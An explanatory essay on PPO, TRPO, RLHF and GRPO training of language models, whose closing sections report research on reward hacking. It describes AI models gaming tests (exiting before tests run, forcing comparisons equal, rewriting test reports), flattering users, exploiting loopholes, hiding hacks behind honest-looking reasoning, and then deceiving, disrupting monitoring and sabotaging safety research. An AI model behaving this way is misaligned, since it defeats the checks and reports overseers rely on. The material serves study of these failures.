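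In the slides, Quarel tries to derive the ratio objective from the vanilla objective by removing a logarithm, and justifies this with "log is monotonic/Jensens theorem/idk". Neither reason works, because removing a logarithm inside a weighted sum can move the maximum. Suppose a bandit's two arms give rewards of 2 and 1, the old policy pulls each half the time, and there is no baseline. The optimal policy always pulls the better arm, and this maximizes the objective with the ratio, but the objective with the logarithm is highest when the agent pulls that arm two thirds of the time.

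The real justification concerns the gradient at the point where the updates start. The old policy is a constant, so ∇ρₜ = ∇π_θ/π_old. At θ = θ_old the denominator equals π_θ, and ∇π_θ/π_θ is ∇log π_θ. Therefore:

∇L(θ) at θ_old = E[∇log π_θ(aₜ|sₜ) Âₜ]

This is the policy gradient. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) explains that a small enough step that improves the surrogate also improves the true return, but the argument doesn't establish how small the step must be. The ratio corrects for the new policy's different actions, but the states in the batch still come from the old policy. A very different policy would reach states that the batch contains no information about.

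### TRPO's limit on the update

Trust region policy optimization (TRPO) limits how much each update can change the policy. It measures the change with the *KL divergence*, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. Schulman and colleagues proved that the new policy's return is at least the surrogate (plus a constant) minus C times the largest KL divergence in any state, where C = 4εγ/(1 − γ)² and ε is the largest absolute advantage. An update that raises this lower bound is guaranteed to improve the policy. But with γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, C is 39,600, a penalty so large that the updates would be tiny.

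TRPO therefore replaces the penalty with a constraint:

maximise L(θ) subject to E[KL(π_old(·|sₜ), π_θ(·|sₜ))] ≤ δ

Here δ is a chosen limit, not the temporal-difference error. The constraint applies to the average over visited states, but the proof requires it to hold at the worst state, so TRPO loses the guarantee. In practice, it still tended to improve steadily. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) applies the bound to language model training with verifiable rewards.

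TRPO is complex because each update has to solve a constrained problem using a quadratic approximation. It also doesn't work with dropout or with an actor and critic that share weights.

### PPO's clipped objective

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, wanted TRPO's reliability from ordinary gradient steps. Their main objective is:

L_CLIP(θ) = E[min(ρₜÂₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Âₜ)]

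The clip function replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest end of the range. This ε is a new setting, often 0.2, which makes the range 0.8 to 1.2. Four cases show what the formula does:

| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Minimum | Gradient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 | No |
| +2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 | Yes, raises the probability |
| −2 | 1.5 | −3.0 | −2.4 | −3.0 | Yes, lowers the probability |
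| −2 | 0.5 | −1.0 | −1.6 | −1.6 | No |

In the first row, a good action is already 50% more likely than before. The minimum picks the clipped term, which is constant, so this sample contributes no gradient. The same happens in the last row, where a bad action has already become much less likely. In the middle rows, the policy has moved the wrong way, and the gradient remains nonzero so that training can correct it.

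Clipping removes the incentive to push the ratio beyond 0.8 or 1.2, but as *Simple Policy Optimization* (2024) points out, it doesn't keep the ratio within that range. Every batch starts at a ratio of 1, where clipping has no effect, so a single step with a high learning rate can overshoot the range. A sample outside the range then has no gradient to bring it back. All the samples also share one network, so updates for some actions can push the ratios of others further out. Some implementations add a second safeguard. OpenAI's *Proximal Policy Optimization* documents a version that stops updating on a batch early, based on an estimate of the KL divergence.

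Schulman and colleagues compared objectives on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three runs on each and scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Clipping with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82. The best version with a KL penalty instead of clipping averaged 0.74, and the surrogate with no limit averaged −0.39, mostly because it scored very badly on one task. These results are good evidence that updates need a limit, but weaker evidence that clipping should provide it. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, in *Implementation Matters in Deep RL*, later traced most of PPO's advantage over TRPO to code details outside the core algorithm. Clipping's clearest advantage is that it is simple and takes little compute. Researchers are still looking for alternatives, for example in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026).

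### The training loop

ICLR Blog Track's *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2022) reconstructs what OpenAI's official code does, including much that the paper leaves out. With its Atari settings, one round of training goes as follows:

1. **Collect rollouts.** Eight copies of the game each run for 128 steps under the current policy, which gives 1,024 transitions. The program stores each action's log-probability and the critic's value along with the usual data. Episodes don't have to finish, because the next round carries on from the same point.
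2. **Compute advantages.** The program applies GAE with γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95. If an episode is unfinished, the critic's value for the next state stands in for the remaining rewards. Each advantage plus the critic's old value gives the critic a target, V_target.
3. **Shuffle and split.** The 1,024 transitions go into four minibatches of 256, so that each pass uses every transition once.
4. **Update.** For each minibatch, the program rescales the advantages to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It then takes a gradient step to increase L_CLIP − c₁(V(s) − V_target)² + c₂H, where H is the policy's *entropy*, a measure of how random it is. Four passes make 16 steps.
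5. **Discard the data.** The updated policy becomes the old policy, and the next round begins.

The entropy bonus, with c₂ = 0.01 here, discourages the policy from settling on one action too early. PyTorch's optimisers minimise by default, so the code has to flip the sign of the whole objective. PPO can't keep reusing a batch the way DQN reuses old transitions from its replay buffer, because PPO's ratio and advantages both refer to the policy that collected the batch.

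Some details in the official code aren't worth copying. For example, it also clips the critic's loss, but in the experiments that the ICLR Blog Track study cites, this either didn't help or hurt performance. The actor and critic share a network by default, but separate networks clearly did better in simple environments.

### How to tell whether PPO works

The study's numerical checks cover the ratio, the KL divergence and the final score. The other entries in this table follow from the definitions.

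| What to log | Healthy | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio on the first minibatch of a round | 1, apart from rounding | Anything else means the program isn't reproducing the probabilities from the rollout |
| Approximate KL divergence | Usually below 0.02 | A high value means the policy is changing too fast |
| Share of samples that clipping affects | Zero at first, then some in later passes | Always zero suggests tiny steps or overwritten log-probabilities |
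| Entropy | Near its maximum at first (0.69 for two actions), then a gradual fall | A sudden fall means the agent has stopped exploring; no fall suggests it isn't learning |
| Episode return | Rises, with some noise | Flat, or a rise followed by a collapse |

Averaging (ρ − 1) − log ρ over the samples gives a less noisy estimate of the KL divergence than averaging −log ρ. The policy and value losses are mainly useful for comparing against a reference implementation with the same settings.

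The hardest bugs to find are those that leave enough of the algorithm intact for the agent to improve:

- The program recomputes the "old" log-probabilities before every step. The ratio is then always 1 and clipping never happens, so the agent is running the vanilla policy gradient repeatedly on stale data.
- The objective has the clip but not the minimum. Samples in the middle two rows of the earlier table lose their gradient, and the policy can't correct those mistakes.
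- GAE doesn't reset where an episode ends, so an action just before a fall gets credit for the start of the next episode.
- The program draws minibatches at random with replacement instead of shuffling. Each pass then misses about 37% of the data.
- The entropy term has the wrong sign, which rewards the agent for becoming predictable.

The official code also has a flaw of this kind. It treats reaching the time limit as a real end to the episode, which is the mistake described earlier for DQN. The ICLR Blog Track study copies this flaw on purpose to match the original results.

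CartPole is easy enough that an agent with one of these bugs might still solve it. The study's stricter test is the Atari game Breakout, where a faithful PPO implementation should score about 400, but many public ones don't. Scores differ even among OpenAI's versions, with the original paper's code at 275, a later revision at 114, and the final version at 409 when rerun for the study.

Participants' confidence that they could build a PPO agent rose from 5.5 to 9.0 out of 10 in ARENA 7.0 and from 2.9 to 7.6 in ARENA 8.0. In both runs, the final score was 0.3 points lower than for DQN. Participants could easily overrate themselves on PPO, since they may have watched an agent learn without knowing that it had a bug.

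## Training language models with RLHF and verifiable rewards, and how rewards go wrong

A language model is already a policy. Given some text, it outputs a probability for every possible next *token* (a word or part of a word), and it writes by sampling one token after another. PPO can therefore train it in much the same way as a CartPole agent. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the action is the next token. The environment only adds that token to the text. An episode ends when the model produces an end token or reaches a length limit, and the model usually receives a single reward for the whole answer at that point.

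The model can already write, so it doesn't start with random actions as a new CartPole agent does. But it chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at each step, and a single reward at the end applies to hundreds of choices. Programmers often set γ to 1 because with γ = 0.99, the first token of a 200-token answer would get only about 14% of the final reward.

### Learning a reward from preferences

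No program can reliably check whether an explanation of opportunity cost is clear, so RLHF relies on human judgement. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and a *reward model* learns to predict their choices. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, built theirs from language models with an added output that gives a single score, r. The usual formula turns the scores of answers A and B into a probability:

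P(people prefer A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the predicted chance that people prefer A is 73%. The training loss is minus the logarithm of the probability predicted for the actual choice, which is 0.31 if they chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. The loss depends only on the difference between scores, so adding 10 to all of them doesn't change it. A score therefore means little without the starting model's average for comparison.

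The language model then trains against this score minus a penalty for drifting away from its starting point:

R = r(x, y) − β log(π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer and π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model. If an answer scores 2.0, β is 0.1 and the log-ratio is 5, the reward is 2.0 − 0.1 × 5 = 1.5. A log-ratio of 5 means the answer is now about 148 times as likely as it was at the start. The log-ratio averaged over the model's own answers is the KL divergence from the starting model. Unlike this penalty, PPO's clipping only discourages large changes within one round of training, so many small changes can still add up.

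The penalty is there because the reward model learned from a limited range of answers, and its scores are least reliable on text unlike those answers. The policy that maximises the average of R gives each answer its original probability times e^(r/β), where β is the penalty's weight, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. One extra point of score therefore multiplies an answer's odds relative to another answer by about 22,000 when β = 0.1, but by only about 2.7 when β = 1.

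The log-ratio also helps find bugs. It should be zero for every answer before the first update. If it stays at zero while the policy's weights change, the "frozen" copy probably shares them. Another common mistake is matching the model's outputs to tokens that are off by one position, because the output at each token is a prediction for the next one. The loss should also leave out the prompt, which the model didn't write.

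Libraries can hide all of these details, which was a complaint about ARENA 2.0. McDougall and O'Rourke (2023) reported in *ARENA 2.0* that participants who had come to learn RLHF felt they had learned a little but wanted to build more of it from first principles. The organisers promised more work from scratch. ARENA still lists the Hugging Face libraries among the week's topics, so participants probably both use libraries and write their own code. In ARENA 8.0, participants' confidence that they could implement RLHF rose from 4.6 to 8.5 out of 10 over the course. The final score is higher than the 7.6 for building PPO itself, but the RLHF question assumes a ready-made PPO implementation.

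### Verifiable rewards and GRPO

When answers are easy to check, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a check, and the training algorithm can stay the same. Lambert's *The Rise of Reasoning Models* gives the example of adding up the primes below 20, where the reward is 1 if the model's final answer is 77. For a program that computes Fibonacci numbers, the reward can depend on whether it passes tests. Open-Reasoner-Zero, an early open RLVR project, used ordinary PPO with γ and λ both set to 1, which makes each token's advantage the final reward minus the critic's estimate.

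GRPO does without the critic, which for a language model can be a second network as large as the first. It samples a group of answers to the same question and compares their rewards:

Âᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose four answers get rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. (PyTorch's default standard deviation divides by n − 1 instead of n, which would give ±0.87.) If only one answer is right, its advantage is +1.73 and the others get −0.58, so rare successes have a larger effect. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage, including any sensible steps in a wrong answer.

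If all the answers in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group adds nothing to the reward gradient. The code also has to avoid dividing by zero. Such uniform groups are common when questions are too hard or too easy. With eight answers per group and a 1% success rate, about 92% of groups are all wrong. At a 20% success rate, about 17% are uniform, and at 50%, fewer than 1% are. Lambert lists several projects that test questions in advance and keep those the model gets right roughly 20 to 80% of the time. Others discard uniform groups during training and sample more.

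The way the program averages the loss can also change what the model learns. If it averages over the tokens within each answer first, each token in a long wrong answer gets a smaller penalty than each token in a short one, so training does less to discourage long wrong answers. Averaging over all the tokens in the batch removes this bias.

Many projects that train on single-step maths problems set the KL penalty to zero, on the theory that a correct answer is harder to fake than a high score from a reward model. Lambert notes that the penalty is returning for longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent, mainly to keep training stable. LoRA saves memory in all of these methods, partly because the program can recover the starting model by switching off LoRA's added parameters instead of storing a separate frozen copy.

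### Choosing a reward for SpinnyPole

ARENA's public documents contain little about *reward misspecification*, when a reward fails to express what its designer wants. McDougall and O'Rourke planned reading groups on it for the days when participants were implementing RLHF, but the lists of RL content for ARENA 7.0 and 8.0 don't mention it. It may still have come up in a lecture or an exercise.

In the 2023 slides, Quarel includes Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* among the core assumptions of RL. It holds that anything we mean by a goal can be expressed as maximising the expected total of a single number received over time. Even if this is true and a suitable reward exists, the designer still has to find it. That can be hard even in a simple physics simulation like SpinnyPole, the pole-spinning task whose reward Quarel left blank.

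One obvious reward is the pole's angular velocity, counted as positive in one direction and negative in the other. Ignoring discounting, the total over an episode is proportional to the net angle the pole has turned, so rocking back and forth earns nothing, as intended. But a fast spin in the negative direction earns a large negative total, although the task doesn't specify a direction. An agent whose pole is turning that way can also avoid further negative reward by driving off the track, because that ends the episode.

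Taking the absolute value fixes both problems but creates another, because the total now measures how far the pole has travelled in either direction. A pole that hangs down and swings 90 degrees to each side travels 360 degrees per cycle, so it earns as much as a pole that makes one full turn in the same time. Spinning can still earn more if the agent gets the pole moving fast enough, but an agent that learns to swing first may never discover this. Rewarding only completed turns would give swinging no reward, but an untrained agent might never earn anything.

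All of this assumes that the pole can spin, but the slide's leftover 12-degree limit prevents that. With the absolute-speed reward, the agent's best strategy would be to shake the pole quickly within the limit for all 1,000 steps. With the signed reward, it would gain most by letting the pole fall in the rewarded direction. In either case the learning curve would rise even though the agent never did the task, so the only way to notice the problem is to watch the agent.

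The simulator could also produce unearned reward. It uses Euler's method with 20-millisecond steps, and the simplest version of that method adds a little energy to a swinging pendulum at every step. An agent could gain speed from these errors and earn reward for it under both the signed and the absolute reward.

### Reward hacking in language models

*Reward hacking*, also called *specification gaming*, is when an agent earns a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the reward. Some researchers use "reward hacking" only for exploitation during training, while others use it for any exploitation of a score.

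Gao and colleagues measured the problem for RLHF in 2022. (Hilton, whose deep learning curriculum ARENA drew on, was a coauthor.) Human ratings are expensive, so a large reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people. Its "gold" scores labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, learned from those labels. The researchers then trained language models against the proxies and tracked both scores. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. For RL, the gold score fitted this curve:

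R = d(α − β log d), where d = √KL

Here α and β are fitted constants, and this β isn't the penalty weight. The curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), and training past that point makes the answers worse by the gold standard. Larger reward models and more preference data both helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance.

The fall in the gold score suggests that training found answers that the proxy systematically overrated. Random errors in the proxy don't easily explain it. If the proxy were the gold score plus independent noise, with both normally distributed, training would still raise the gold score, though by less than the proxy score. If the gold score and the noise had equal variance, for example, the gold score would rise half as much as the proxy score.

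The KL penalty kept the model closer to its starting point, but at any given distance from that point the gold score was no better than without the penalty, so the effect was like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warned that this result could depend on their settings. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) cites later work that found the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on preferences, without a reward model.

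Something similar happened in a deployed product in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o flatter users and encourage their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward signal that had limited sycophancy. Offline tests and a trial with a small number of users both looked good, but the trial was unlikely to catch the problem because it also measured what users liked. Some expert testers had said the model felt "slightly" off, but OpenAI released it anyway and began withdrawing it three days later.

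A reward's effects can also spread beyond the situations where it applies. OpenAI trained its models to offer a "Nerdy" personality, and in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward for this favoured answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of those mentioning goblins. During training, the habit also grew at nearly the same relative rate in answers without the Nerdy prompt, where the reward didn't apply. OpenAI then used some of the model's outputs as training data, which reinforced the habit.

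Lambert argues that maths and code give unambiguous rewards and so avoid the reward hacking of RLHF. This is much more convincing for a maths problem with one right answer than for code, because a program can pass its tests without doing what the tests are meant to check. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of open models before and after RL training for reasoning, which included verifiable rewards in every case. It used eight settings with a loophole, such as a coding problem where one of the tests expects a wrong output. The trained models exploited the loopholes more often in every pair, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Part of the increase may reflect ability, since some of the earlier models weren't good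 enough at the harder tasks to cheat on them.

Telling a model not to cheat doesn't reliably help. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces figures from the evaluation organisation METR. The rate of reward hacking was 80% with both the original prompt and "Please do not cheat", and 95% with a request to use only the methods the task's designer intended. By July 2026, OpenAI models had attacked the systems of Hugging Face and several other organisations, apparently to cheat on tests.

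### From cheating on tests to wider misalignment

In 2025 Anthropic reported that learning to hack rewards could make a model misbehave in unrelated ways. Golechha, Black and Bloom describe the experiment, and their attempt to reproduce it at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. The model first learns about certain hacks, either from its prompt or from training on synthetic documents that describe them. It is then trained with RL on coding problems that it can hack in three ways. It can make a program exit with a success code before the tests run, make every comparison come out as equal, or rewrite the test report. The researchers then test the model for misalignment in situations unrelated to those problems.

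According to Rogero's summary of Anthropic's results, hacking led to much more deception, disruption of monitoring and sabotage of safety research. Applying RLHF afterwards removed the bad behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. *Inoculation prompting* worked better. In this method, developers tell the model during training that hacking is acceptable, so that it doesn't learn to hack against instructions.

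AISI used four open models with between 7 and 120 billion parameters. All four learned to hack in most runs where the prompt described the hacks but told the models not to use them. With the synthetic documents alone, only the two Olmo models did. The wider misalignment varied between evaluations. The worst model trained on documents alone, a 7-billion-parameter Olmo, gave misaligned responses 65% of the time on an evaluation called Frame Colleague, but between 2.5% and 5.5% on three others. Inoculation prompting didn't clearly help in AISI's test either. The replication supports the claim that this can happen outside Anthropic, but not that it happens reliably. AISI copied Anthropic's three hacks but used different models and a different training pipeline, which may explain the weaker results. AISI also suggests that, with only three hacks, its models may have memorised them without learning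 anything more general.

AISI also found evidence that the KL penalty could make hacking harder to spot by reading a model's reasoning. In two comparisons, models trained with the penalty more often hacked while their written reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem, but two comparisons are too few to be sure.

### What participants could observe themselves

A participant can reproduce the SpinnyPole failures with only a laptop. To reproduce overoptimisation, they would also need a small language model and a second, better score that isn't used in training. They could copy Gao and colleagues' design at a smaller scale, using a larger reward model in place of human judgements, and plot both scores against the KL divergence. Running it with several values of β would also show whether the penalty does more than slow training down.

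A faulty verifier is even easier to study. In a toy task from *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a language model must translate six digits into twelve using a rule in the prompt, but the verifier checks only the last two. A random string of twelve 1s and 2s passes one time in four and is fully correct one time in 4,096, so the model is far more likely to produce a hack (a wrong answer that passes) by chance than the right answer. Correct answers and hacks get the same reward, so GRPO gives them the same advantage. Because a program can also check all twelve digits, participants could see exactly when the reward diverges from the real success rate.

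*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) does this more thoroughly with 4-billion-parameter models and seven verifiers, each with a different fault. It also shows that rewards based only on the final outcome stopped providing a useful signal within a few steps, which is a practical difficulty for short exercises.

Spontaneous cheating on realistic coding problems is harder to produce. The research group EleutherAI built about 750 problems with 26 types of exploit. In its *Investigating reward hacking*, Qwen models learned to hack very slowly unless the prompt asked them to look for hacks. A participant who sees no cheating after an afternoon of training has therefore learned little about whether the reward is sound. Cheating is hard to find even in frontier models. For *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR researchers read unusually high-scoring runs by hand and used another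 model to flag suspicious ones, and both methods produced many false alarms.

Participants could not reproduce the spread from reward hacking to other misbehaviour from scratch in a one-week exercise. AISI used a supercomputer for most of its training and still got inconsistent results. But it has published some of the trained models, so participants could test one for misalignment without training it.
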